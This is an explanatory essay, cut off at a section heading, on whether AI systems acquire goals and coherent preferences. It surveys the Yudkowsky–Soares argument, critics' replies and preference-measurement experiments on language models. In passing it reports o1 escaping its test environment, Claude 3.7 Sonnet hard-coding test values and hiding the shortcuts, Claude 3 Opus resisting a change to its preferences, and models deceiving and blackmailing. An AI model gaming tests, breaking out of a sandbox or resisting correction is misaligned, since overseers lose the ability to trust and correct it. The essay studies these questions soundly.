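Davis returned to the two characters in *The Standard Analogy*, where Simplicia asks why gradual progress in making machines behave like people isn't also progress on making AI safe. A commenter replied that Simplicia doesn't seem to have an argument for why this progress should reassure Doomimir.

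### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the case to a wider audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they again define wanting by behaviour and write that building AI systems that can do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause the AIs to want things". This is a more cautious claim than saying that such a system without wants would be a contradiction.

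*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* suggests that an AI system without much initiative might cure Alzheimer's disease if a simple drug turned out to work. It says that a cure for cancer seems more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology, and that a cure for ageing would surely need a system persistent and strategic enough to work out the biochemistry for itself. This partly meets Christiano's request for an example, but curing ageing is about as distant a test as going to the Moon.

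They also cite OpenAI's model o1, which escaped its test environment during a computer security exercise to fix a broken test, although OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. *Aren't AIs just tools?* adds that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the exact values a test expected, and that users reported it hiding such shortcuts in other files.

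The o1 case shows a model persisting with the exercise it had been given, and nothing suggests that a different prompt would have failed to redirect it. The Claude case is better evidence for Soares's second claim, because neither Anthropic nor the users wanted the model to cheat. But it fits Christiano's expectation that training produces a drive toward whatever earns reward at least as well as it fits a theory about long tasks.

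Yudkowsky and Soares also note that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because customers and investors want this. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they argue that passivity is in tension with usefulness. Their critics doubt that the tension is unavoidable. A reviewer in The Argument (*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*) said their book implicitly assumes that nobody can soon build smarter-than-human AI without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The reviewer complained that the book barely argues for this premise, which the oracle objection denies. Another reviewer, in Computational Complexity (*Computers Don't Want*, 2025), had no doubt that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questioned whether we should reason about AI as though it has agency and preferences.

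In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses a related argument that training a model to achieve many different goals teaches it to seek power everywhere, because gaining power helps with nearly all of them. He calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that its supporters mistake for proof. He objects particularly to the hidden assumption that a model pursues one narrow, coherent goal and works out everything else as a means to it. He says Anthropic's research shows that models inherit many humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they learn to predict. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas, and it can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model doesn't have to choose its methods from the goal alone.

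Amodei nevertheless accepts much of what Soares expected. He writes that models become more coherent over the long term as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. He also expects some of the strange behaviours that training produces to persist, and some of those to be destructive. A model might learn from science fiction that AI systems rebel, or conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat everyone else. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without having calculated that power is useful. He therefore considers misalignment a real risk but rejects the claim that theory alone shows that it is inevitable or even probable. His evidence comes largely from models that his own company builds and sells, although he also reports that researchers have seen AI systems deceive and blackmail.

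*Alignment will happen by default* revived the original objection in late 2025 in a slightly different form. It argued that models had remained "really nice and somewhat naive" even as developers applied more and more reinforcement learning and the models kept getting smarter. This is evidence more about what models want than about whether they want anything. A system could pursue a long project stubbornly and be pleasant throughout, which is what the reviewer who suggested that integrity might outweigh ambition had in mind.

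### What people predicted in advance

Defenders claim at least one successful prediction. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences, and defenders say informed people had predicted such behaviour since the 2000s. Omohundro had certainly done so by 2008. But a critic objected that defenders dismiss contrary evidence on the grounds that language models are too stupid or merely imitate people. If a language model's resistance counts as evidence for the argument, its compliance should count as evidence against it.

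Most of the predictions in the dispute are hard to score, because few of them came with a deadline.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2007 | Advanced systems will adopt an explicit utility function if their designers don't supply one | None |
| Soares, 2023 | Systems that succeed at long tasks will show more wanting | None |
| A commenter, 2023 | Agents' goals may become hidden if reinforcement learning supplies most of their ability | None |
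| A commenter, 2023 | AI won't reliably trade on its own behalf until it clearly wants things | None |
| A commenter, 2023 | AI will write novels as good as published ones without general goal pursuit | December 1, 2025 |

The commenter who made the prediction about novels gave a 70% chance that AI could write novels that would win at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be people who didn't know which book was which, or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If AI could do this, the commenter gave an 85% chance that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could too. Together, these estimates imply about a 60% chance that tool-like systems could pass this test by the deadline.

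The deadline has passed, and nobody in the discussion has reported the results of such a comparison. A result would have settled only half the question, because there was no agreed way to measure how tool-like a system is. Someone replied that this was almost the whole disagreement, and that measuring it would take substantial scientific progress. The commenter answered that Soares must have observed something that led him to judge that GPT models didn't want much, and suggested asking AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. This proposal is reasonable, because if nobody can recognize wanting well enough to settle a bet, neither side can claim that language models lack it.

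Another participant defined a system as tool-like if we can't usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if a random sample of its behaviour would almost never contain a powerful optimizer that resists correction. The participant judged that most base models come close to meeting this definition, but that systems trained on rare and distant rewards do not. This agrees with the commenter who expected reinforcement learning to make models more agentic, so there was at least some basis in 2023 for predicting when the delay would end.

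### How far should the evidence move us?

We can estimate the effect of the evidence with made-up numbers. Suppose someone starts with even odds between two views. On the "delay" view, AI systems will come to pursue goals consistently as they master long tasks. On the "undercut" view, capability doesn't bring such goals with it. The person then learns that the first broadly capable models show little sign of wanting anything. Suppose this had a probability of 0.5 on the delay view and 0.9 on the undercut view. By Bayes' rule,

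P(delay | evidence) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 0.36

The evidence counts against the delay view but doesn't come close to refuting it. The result depends heavily on the first 0.5, the probability of weak wanting if the delay view is true. If Soares is right that weak performance on long tasks made weak wanting equally likely on both views, that probability becomes 0.9 and the person stays at even odds. Someone who took Omohundro to mean that any capable system would pursue goals might have set it at 0.2, which lowers the probability of the delay view to about 0.18. Soares explained his expectation after the models had appeared, so we can't tell what number he would have chosen before then.

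Repeating the calculation for every chatbot would also be a mistake. Five independent observations of this strength would reduce the probability to about 5%, but developers trained the early chatbots in similar ways, so the fifth added little evidence beyond the first.

Later evidence could move the estimate either way. Suppose developers train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and the chance that these models become hard to redirect is 0.6 on the delay view and 0.2 on the undercut view. If the models do become hard to redirect, the probability of the delay view rises from 0.36 to about 0.63, and if they don't, it falls to about 0.22.

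If the delay view is right, models should become harder to control with prompts as their tasks get longer. Success at long tasks wouldn't be enough to confirm the view, because both sides expect systems that complete such tasks to be persistent. Models that got most of their ability from reinforcement learning would count against the view if they could run projects for months in unfamiliar fields, yet stopped when told to and pursued the opposite goal equally well on the next prompt.

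Developers also train models to obey, which could hide the effect. Omohundro accepted that people could counteract the drives he described, so a defender could attribute obedience to that training. A fairer test would keep the obedience training the same, add more reinforcement learning on long tasks, and measure how often models ignore instructions to stop. A defender could still say that the models were only pretending to obey, like the captive alien, but would then have to explain how anyone could detect the pretence. Defenders could make the delay view easier to test by naming the task length at which they expect resistance to appear, before anyone builds a system that can handle tasks that long.

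## Do language models have consistent preferences, and do they act on them?

To find out what a language model prefers, most researchers ask it to choose between two outcomes, repeat this thousands of times, and check whether the answers fit a single ranking. Large models' answers mostly do, but they often stop fitting when researchers make one of the outcomes slightly better or worse. In the most direct test so far, a model's ranking had no effect on how well the model did its work.

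### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Much of this research follows the method Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They also presented each pair in reverse order, because models often favour the option in one position. A model that always answered "A" would then choose each option half the time.

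A model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so the researchers recorded how often it chose each option and fitted a Thurstonian model to these frequencies. This is a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the outcome whose utility happens to be higher wins. If the utilities vary independently, then

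P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose a parrot's mean utility is 1 higher than a houseplant's, and both variances are 1. The language model should then choose the parrot over the houseplant with probability Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76. If the houseplant's mean is also 1 higher than an umbrella's, and the umbrella has the same variance, then the parrot's mean is 2 higher than the umbrella's, and the language model should choose the parrot over the umbrella with probability Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92. The first two results therefore limit what the third can be. If the language model usually chose the umbrella over the parrot, no means and variances would fit all three results.

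To check the fit, researchers set some comparisons aside, estimate the utilities from the rest, and calculate held-out accuracy, the share of the set-aside comparisons in which the language model chose the option with the higher mean utility. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, and found that held-out accuracy rose steadily with scale. They also found that the probability of circular preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes fell sharply with scale, to below 1% in the largest models. Choosing between each pair by a fair coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of such sets.

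Part of this fall comes from larger models being more decisive. If the parrot, houseplant and umbrella are 1 apart in utility, single answers about them will form a cycle about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.03% if they are 3 apart with the same variances. A list that includes both pet parrots and legal rights for AI may contain many wide gaps in utility, so it is a fairly easy test of transitivity.

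### Lotteries and delayed payments

A model can rank outcomes without maximizing expected utility, which also requires that its utility for a lottery equal the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare lotteries, such as a coin toss between $100 and nothing, with other outcomes. They found that the average difference between a lottery's utility and this weighted average shrank as models got larger.

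They found a similar trend when they didn't state the probabilities. For instance, they compared a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average of its utilities for individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. The discrepancy was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a correlation of about −0.68).

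In another test, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result, for example 70% against 20%. Larger models' utilities for the starting points came closer to what these chances implied. The utilities fit poorly when the researchers replaced these chances with unrealistic ones, so they seemed to reflect how one event leads to another.

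The fitted utilities also implied some disturbing exchange rates, such as GPT-4o trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny such a preference if asked directly. GPT-4o never agreed to such a trade; the researchers calculated the rates by fitting curves to many separate answers. The rates are therefore only as reliable as the assumption that one utility function underlies all those answers.

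One result fits less well with the idea that larger models are more coherent. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a payment's value falls quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. Among other models, hyperbolic curves also fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the models give considerable weight to the distant future, but hyperbolic discounting can also lead to losses.

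Suppose an agent values a payment by dividing it by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the delay in months. It values $1,100 next month at about $917, so it would rather have $1,000 today. If both payments are moved a year later, it values the $1,100 at about $306 and the $1,000 at about $294, so it prefers to wait for the $1,100. If it owns a right to $1,000 in twelve months, it will therefore pay a small fee to exchange this for $1,100 in thirteen. After twelve months, it will pay another fee to reverse the exchange. It ends up with the original $1,000 less two fees, even though its preferences are consistent at each date.

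### Making one option better

If an agent's choices over a fixed list of outcomes are complete and free of cycles, some utility function will fit them. Held-out accuracy measures how well the fitted function predicts choices between new pairs of the same outcomes. It doesn't show how the agent would choose if an outcome changed, and an agent acting in the world will constantly face outcomes that weren't on the list.

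Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by varying outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A-plus to B, where A-plus has more of what makes A good. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome by changing a single property, such as how severe an illness or a recession was. Human reviewers corrected these ladders of seven outcomes. The researchers then kept the 100 of 146 ladders whose order OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably recovered.

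They had each model choose between every step of each ladder and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gave a curve showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. A curve passed if it never fell. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The other 40% or so contained at least one reversal, where the model chose a better version of the outcome less often than a worse one.

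Only some reversals are full cycles, in which a model prefers A-plus to A, A to B, and B to A-plus. For that to happen, the share of choices in favour of the ladder's outcome has to fall from above half to below half. But a curve also fails if the share falls from 50% to 48%, so on average at most 40% of curves contain a full cycle, and probably far fewer.

The models could usually tell which of two steps on the same ladder was better, choosing the better one in about 97% of direct comparisons. Improving an outcome also generally made them more likely to choose it, though not at every step. A simple statistical model that used an outcome's position on the ladder could distinguish held-out choices for that outcome from choices against it with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Shuffling the positions reduced the score to 0.66.

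A curve fails if any of its six steps falls, even slightly. If each step had the same independent chance of going the right way, a pass rate of 59.5% would imply a chance of about 92% per step. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring versions may also have been too similar for the models to distinguish.

| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Curves that never fell, reasoning on |
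|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes preferences more coherent and matters more than scale. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 without it. But the gains for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron were small, and GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

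Their evidence against a simple effect of scale is stronger. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 whether reasoning was on or off. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60.0% of its curves, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The effect of size is hard to isolate, though, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which the researchers suggest might itself make preferences more coherent.

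The pass rate is also an imperfect way to rank models, because a model that ignored every improvement would have flat curves, which never fall, and would pass every time. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and the flattest average curves. With reasoning on, only 58% of its curves had a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration. The one base model in the study had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, but 87% of its curves had a significant trend. The researchers read its token probabilities directly, and these are so fine-grained that they rarely tie, so nearly any irregularity would show up as a fall.

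They also report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

### Noise or several rankings?

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistent answers as noise around one underlying scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption. If noise affects every option equally, choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. For example, if it picks a parrot over a houseplant 76% of the time, and a houseplant over an umbrella equally often, it must pick the parrot over the umbrella at least 76%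 of the time.

Some violations will occur by chance when the number of answers is limited, so the researchers simulated how large the violations would be if each model had a single ranking plus noise. The observed violations were larger than the simulated ones for every combination of model and dataset (p < 0.01).

This rules out equal noise in the utilities of all outcomes, but Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. Suppose a language model nearly always chooses y over z, but its utility for x varies widely. It might then choose x over y 63% of the time and x over z 75% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though x still has the highest average utility and z the lowest. The result therefore weighs against the simplest single-scale model but doesn't rule out every such model.

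The alternative in the paper's title is that a model draws on several rankings. Even that may be too simple, because when Wasson and colleagues measured token probabilities for moral choices, most of their sets of comparisons fit no mixture of rankings.

### Choices between investments and gambles

Models do better in narrow domains where the options come with numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, twelve models chose between investment portfolios described by expected return, from 2% to 18%, and standard deviation, from 10% to 55%. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first.

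All twelve models consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for four models. The researchers had averaged each model's choices over both orders of presentation. Without averaging, the order strongly affected choices between similarly attractive options. When offered two identical portfolios, nine models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating them equally.

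Models also did badly on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option leave the relative odds of choosing the first two unchanged. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers added a portfolio that was plainly worse than another on offer. The addition usually changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another without changing which one it preferred, so it would affect the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

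The researchers summarized each model's attitude to risk with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A higher β means greater aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, and the highest was nearly four times the lowest. The difference can change which investment a model prefers, for example between a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%. At β = 0.0031, the estimate for Qwen 3 8B, the safe portfolio is worth about 4.6 and the risky one about 8.8. At β = 0.0114, the estimate for Ministral 3 8B, they are worth about 3.6 and 0.1. The two models would therefore invest the same person's money differently, though each would be consistent. The researchers could also set β by further training, so developers can choose how averse to risk a model is.

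Tak and colleagues found that models satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often when they reasoned first, and also examined how Qwen3-4B handled gambles. It used the stated probabilities almost exactly as given and showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance.

That preference can violate Savage's axioms. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mixture of red and black balls, and an agent would rather bet on a fair coin than on drawing either color. Preferring the coin to red implies that the agent gives red a probability below one half, and preferring the coin to black implies the same for black. The two probabilities must sum to one, so no probabilities fit both choices.

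Researchers have used the word "completeness" for several properties, and the disputed axiom is harder to test than their scores suggest. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as a sign of completeness that a model chooses decisively and gives the same answer when the question changes form. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* defines completeness as the probability that a model answers with one of the permitted labels. An agent with a preferential gap could score perfectly on both measures, because it has to pick something and might pick the same option every time. To detect the gap, researchers would have to let the agent say that it has no preference, then improve one option slightly and ask again.

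### Do stated beliefs match decisions?

Expected utility depends on probabilities as well as preferences, so a model can't be maximizing expected utility by its stated beliefs if those beliefs are unrelated to its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how stated beliefs relate to decisions, using diagnosis tasks in four medical settings. They gave a model the facts of a case and asked how likely the patient was to have the condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked for a decision.

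If a model's stated probability reflects all the relevant information it uses to make a diagnosis, then the diagnosis should not improve our prediction of whether the patient is ill once we have that probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, and exactly 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 40 of the 100 as ill, and 20 of those are, compared with 10 of the other 60. The stated probability is accurate on average, but the illness rate is 50% among patients the model diagnoses as ill and about 17% among the rest, so the model evidently used information that its stated probability did not reflect.

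The researchers also checked whether the model's decisions shifted in the right direction, toward actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill, as the stated probability of illness rose. They looked for any utility function that would make the shifts consistent, rather than assuming a particular one. But they required utility to depend only on the action and the patient's true condition. If it could also depend on the facts of the case, they could make any behavior look consistent by giving a utility of 1 to whatever the model did, as Shah did for his twitching robot.

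Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities were imperfect summaries of what the models used in their decisions, but that the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models.

If stated probabilities are good enough, researchers can work backward from decisions to preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes how to do this for models that can diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Suppose a model chooses between diagnosing illness and deferring, and diagnoses only when its stated probability is above 80%. At that threshold, a 20% chance of a wrong diagnosis must be as bad as deferring, so the model acts as though deferring is one-fifth as bad as a wrong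 diagnosis.

A model can decide badly because it has a mistaken belief or because it chooses poorly given a correct one. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring these errors separately, using tasks with a stated utility function. Suppose the stated costs justify treating anyone with at least a 20% risk, and the evidence puts a patient's risk at 30%. A model that withholds treatment because it estimates the risk at 10% has misjudged the evidence, but its choice is consistent with maximizing expected utility. If it correctly estimates the risk at 30% and still withholds treatment, it has failed to maximize expected utility.

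### How far beliefs fail to fit together

In their Dutch-book experiments with stock returns, Andrews and Sarkar also compared coherence with accuracy. The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. But the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

This is some evidence that capability and coherence go together, at least for beliefs. But coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. Giving the most coherent model a news headline about the company made its forecasts less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also produced larger contradictions.

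Better text prediction won't necessarily remove such contradictions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that even a perfect predictor of its training text can be exploited. Suppose 60% of the people who write about a claim in one language say it is true, but only 40% of those who write in another language do. A perfect text predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in the first language and 0.4 in the second. Someone can sell the predictor a $1 bet on the claim for 60 cents in the first language and buy it back for 40 cents in the second, making 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Both probabilities match the text, but a user's choice of language isn't evidence about the claim, so an agent betting well would give the same probability in both languages.

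*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* concerns one question asked in different contexts. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a Dutch-book test for the same kind of flaw, using two descriptions of one event. It also describes tests that compare an event with its opposite or with a broader event that includes it.

A model can also be inconsistent over time. If its current price for a bet differs from the price it expects to give after learning more, someone can exploit it. According to *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026), the largest share of a bettor's wealth that someone could take for certain in this way is D/(1 + D). Here D is the total variation distance between the current prediction and the expected later one, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If D is at most 0.25, the guaranteed loss is at most 0.25/1.25, or 20% of the bettor's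 wealth. The formula assumes the bettor can't lose more than it has.

### Offering models what they prefer

A model's ranking of outcomes could be consistent but affect only its answers to questions about rankings. Mazeika and colleagues looked for a wider effect by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still stating a preference, and the model gives up nothing by doing it.

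In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first estimated the preferences of seven models in four domains. Three domains compared lives saved across religions, animal species and countries, and the fourth compared political policies. The estimates fit very well, with a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889 for any model in any domain.

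They then asked the models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three language models compared the two pieces of work, with no information about which prize had been on offer for each.

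| Change to the prompt | How often the first version's work won |
|---|---|
| Preferred prize, compared with a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize, compared with no prize | 40.5% |

Offering models prizes they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work in 8,400 comparisons. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Asking the models to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the judges could detect better work.

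The appeals for effort show that the models could have written better essays. Without that evidence, equal quality would prove little, because an expected-utility maximizer that didn't mind effort would do its best for either prize. Larger differences in utility between the prizes didn't produce larger differences in quality, and the models wrote no better with 1,000 lives at stake than with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing didn't change the result.

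One weakness of the experiment is that both prizes saved lives in three of the four domains, so a model could reasonably treat each as worth its full effort. The comparison with no prize partly addresses this, because a model that gave full effort for any good prize should still have worked harder than it did for none. A second weakness is that a model might not believe a sponsor would fund anything. Harmful prizes did make the work worse, which shows that a prize's description could affect performance. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful prizes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop in performance may be a learned reaction to harmful requests rather than an effect of a general utility function.

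Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted where they advised people to donate and which requests they refused. Effects on the quality of the models' work were mixed or absent. Preferences may therefore influence what a model recommends or refuses without influencing how hard it works. That influence would still matter if someone asked a model to allocate money, because the recommendation might be the whole task.

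Zhou and Ackerman suggest that strange preferences in forced-choice tests are not necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence supports this for the preferences they measured, in short writing tasks. They didn't test the most advanced models, and a preference that doesn't lead a model to write a better essay might still affect what it does in a long task where it chooses its own actions.

### Do models use their abilities to reach a goal?

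In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues gave models a goal and measured how fully the models pursued it. They defined goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities toward a goal. A poor result doesn't by itself show that a model was unwilling, because it may have lacked the ability.

Suppose a model looks up a price correctly almost every time it is asked to. But when it has to find the cheapest of ten suppliers, it looks up three prices and guesses the rest. It could have done much better with an ability it already has, so its goal-directedness is low. A model that looked up all ten prices but misread several would be more goal-directed, though it might still pick the wrong supplier. Everitt and colleagues applied their measure of goal-directedness to four main tasks and found that most of the models they tested, from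 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers changed an agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent coped well when the changes left the task equally difficult and when it had to reach one goal in order to reach another. But harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the network's internal activity before and after it reasoned.

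These changes help to show whether the agent is pursuing its goal, much as rewiring the buttons outside a robot's charger would. If the agent moves toward a distraction because it resembles a goal, its behaviour depends partly on appearances. Researchers chose the goals in both studies, so the results are evidence about persistence within a task but provide little evidence about whether models have goals of their own.

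### Has anyone run a money pump on a language model?

None of these experiments put a model through a series of trades to see whether it would lose something it valued. Andrews and Sarkar calculated what a bettor could have won, but no one could trade on their models' forecasts. An earlier paper, *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), concluded that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it failed to recognize that different sentences meant the same thing, but the paper did not show an actual loss.

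*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) has the design closest to a money pump. The researchers described a situation with a clear objective and several kinds of resource, and asked a model which resource it preferred in every pair. They looked for cycles in its answers and then asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle. This addresses one of Grace's conditions, that the prospect of loss must motivate a system to become coherent. However, agreeing to the change doesn't alter the network's parameters, and the same cycle could return in the next conversation.

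An actual test would give a model a budget, make it a series of offers and compare what it held at the end with what it could have kept. In the portfolio experiments, cycles among clearly different portfolios were rare once the researchers averaged over the order of presentation, so the classic money pump would seldom work. But a seller could choose the order. If a model favors whichever option comes first, and two portfolios are almost equally good, the seller could list the one the model doesn't hold first, charge a fee for the swap, and then reverse the order in a new conversation and charge to swap back.

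## Does reinforcement learning on long tasks make models pursue goals more consistently?

Developers train language models on long tasks with a checkable result, not on money pumps. A model that drops its plan halfway through such a task gets a lower score, so we should expect this training to make models persist within a task. It is much less certain that the training also gives them goals that stay the same from one task to the next.

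### How a score for the result changes each choice

The aim of this training is to raise J(θ), the average score that a network with parameters θ earns over its rollouts. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here R is the score of a rollout, and b is a baseline, such as the average score on the same task. The model's action at step t is aₜ, and hₜ is everything the model has read and written before that step. π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gave that action. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that increases a quantity fastest, and E stands for the average over rollouts.

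The formula comes from differentiating the average score, which is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of each rollout's probability times its score. That probability is a product of the model's probabilities for its own actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out when differentiated because they don't depend on θ. Developers can therefore train a model on a task without a mathematical description of it, as long as they can run the task and score the result. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction unchanged but makes individual estimates less noisy.

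Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program, and two pass the tests. The average score is 0.25, so every action in the two successful attempts gets a weight of 0.75 and every action in the other six gets −0.25. Training makes all the actions in the successful attempts more probable, including useless ones such as reading the same file twice. Over many attempts, the effects on useless actions roughly cancel out because those actions turn up about as often in failures, while actions that make success more likely become more probable overall.

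Persistence is one of the behaviors that training still reinforces after this averaging. Suppose that after a failed test the model gives up half the time and tries another approach half the time. Giving up always scores 0, while another approach works 40% of the time and so scores 0.4 on average. The average score from that point is 0.2, so trying again is 0.2 better than average and giving up is 0.2 worse. Training therefore makes the model more likely to try again, even though nobody told it to persist.

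### Why the length of the task matters

Suppose a model has a fixed chance at every step of losing track of its goal, for example by forgetting what it was asked to do, and that doing so once ruins the task. With a 1% chance per step, it finishes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance falls to 0.1%, it finishes about 90% of the time.

| Steps in the task | Success with a 1% risk per step | Success with a 0.1% risk per step |
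|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The same improvement in steadiness raises the success rate by about 4 percentage points on a five-step task and 54 on a 100-step task. Training therefore rewards steadiness much more on long tasks than on short ones. But a task can be too long to learn from. A model with a 1% risk of failure at each step would finish a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, so training would have almost no successful rollouts to reinforce.

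A model can improve in this way and still make mistakes. If it loses track of the task at 1% of steps but notices and recovers nine times out of ten, only 0.1% of steps cause it to fail, and it again finishes about 90% of 100-step tasks. So it can be worth using many steps to reread the request or check earlier notes. The risk varies from step to step in real tasks, but the calculation shows why success at long tasks should come with the kind of persistence that Soares called wanting.

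### What the score doesn't correct

Training corrects an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers the model's score on the training tasks. The coding agent described earlier might pay $5 to save one minute and then refuse to pay $1 to save ten. If its score depends only on whether the website works at the end, both choices earn the same score and training favors neither. If developers deduct points for time and money at a fixed rate, the inconsistency lowers the score, and training will tend to remove it.

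Where a rollout begins and ends also matters. If an agent goes through all three swaps of a money pump in one rollout and is scored on its final balance, it can learn to refuse such swaps. If each swap happens in a separate rollout and a reviewer rates each one by itself, no score reflects the total loss of three pennies.

Training can even work against stable goals. Suppose half of the training tasks ask an agent to move a website to a new payment provider and the other half ask it to move one back. An agent that takes its goal from the prompt might succeed 90% of the time on both. An agent that prefers the new provider might succeed 95% of the time on the first kind of task but only 50% on the second, for an average of about 73%, so training favours the agent without the preference. As the instructions become more varied, a preference about the outcome is less likely to survive training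 unless it helps with nearly all of them.

### Why stable goals might follow anyway

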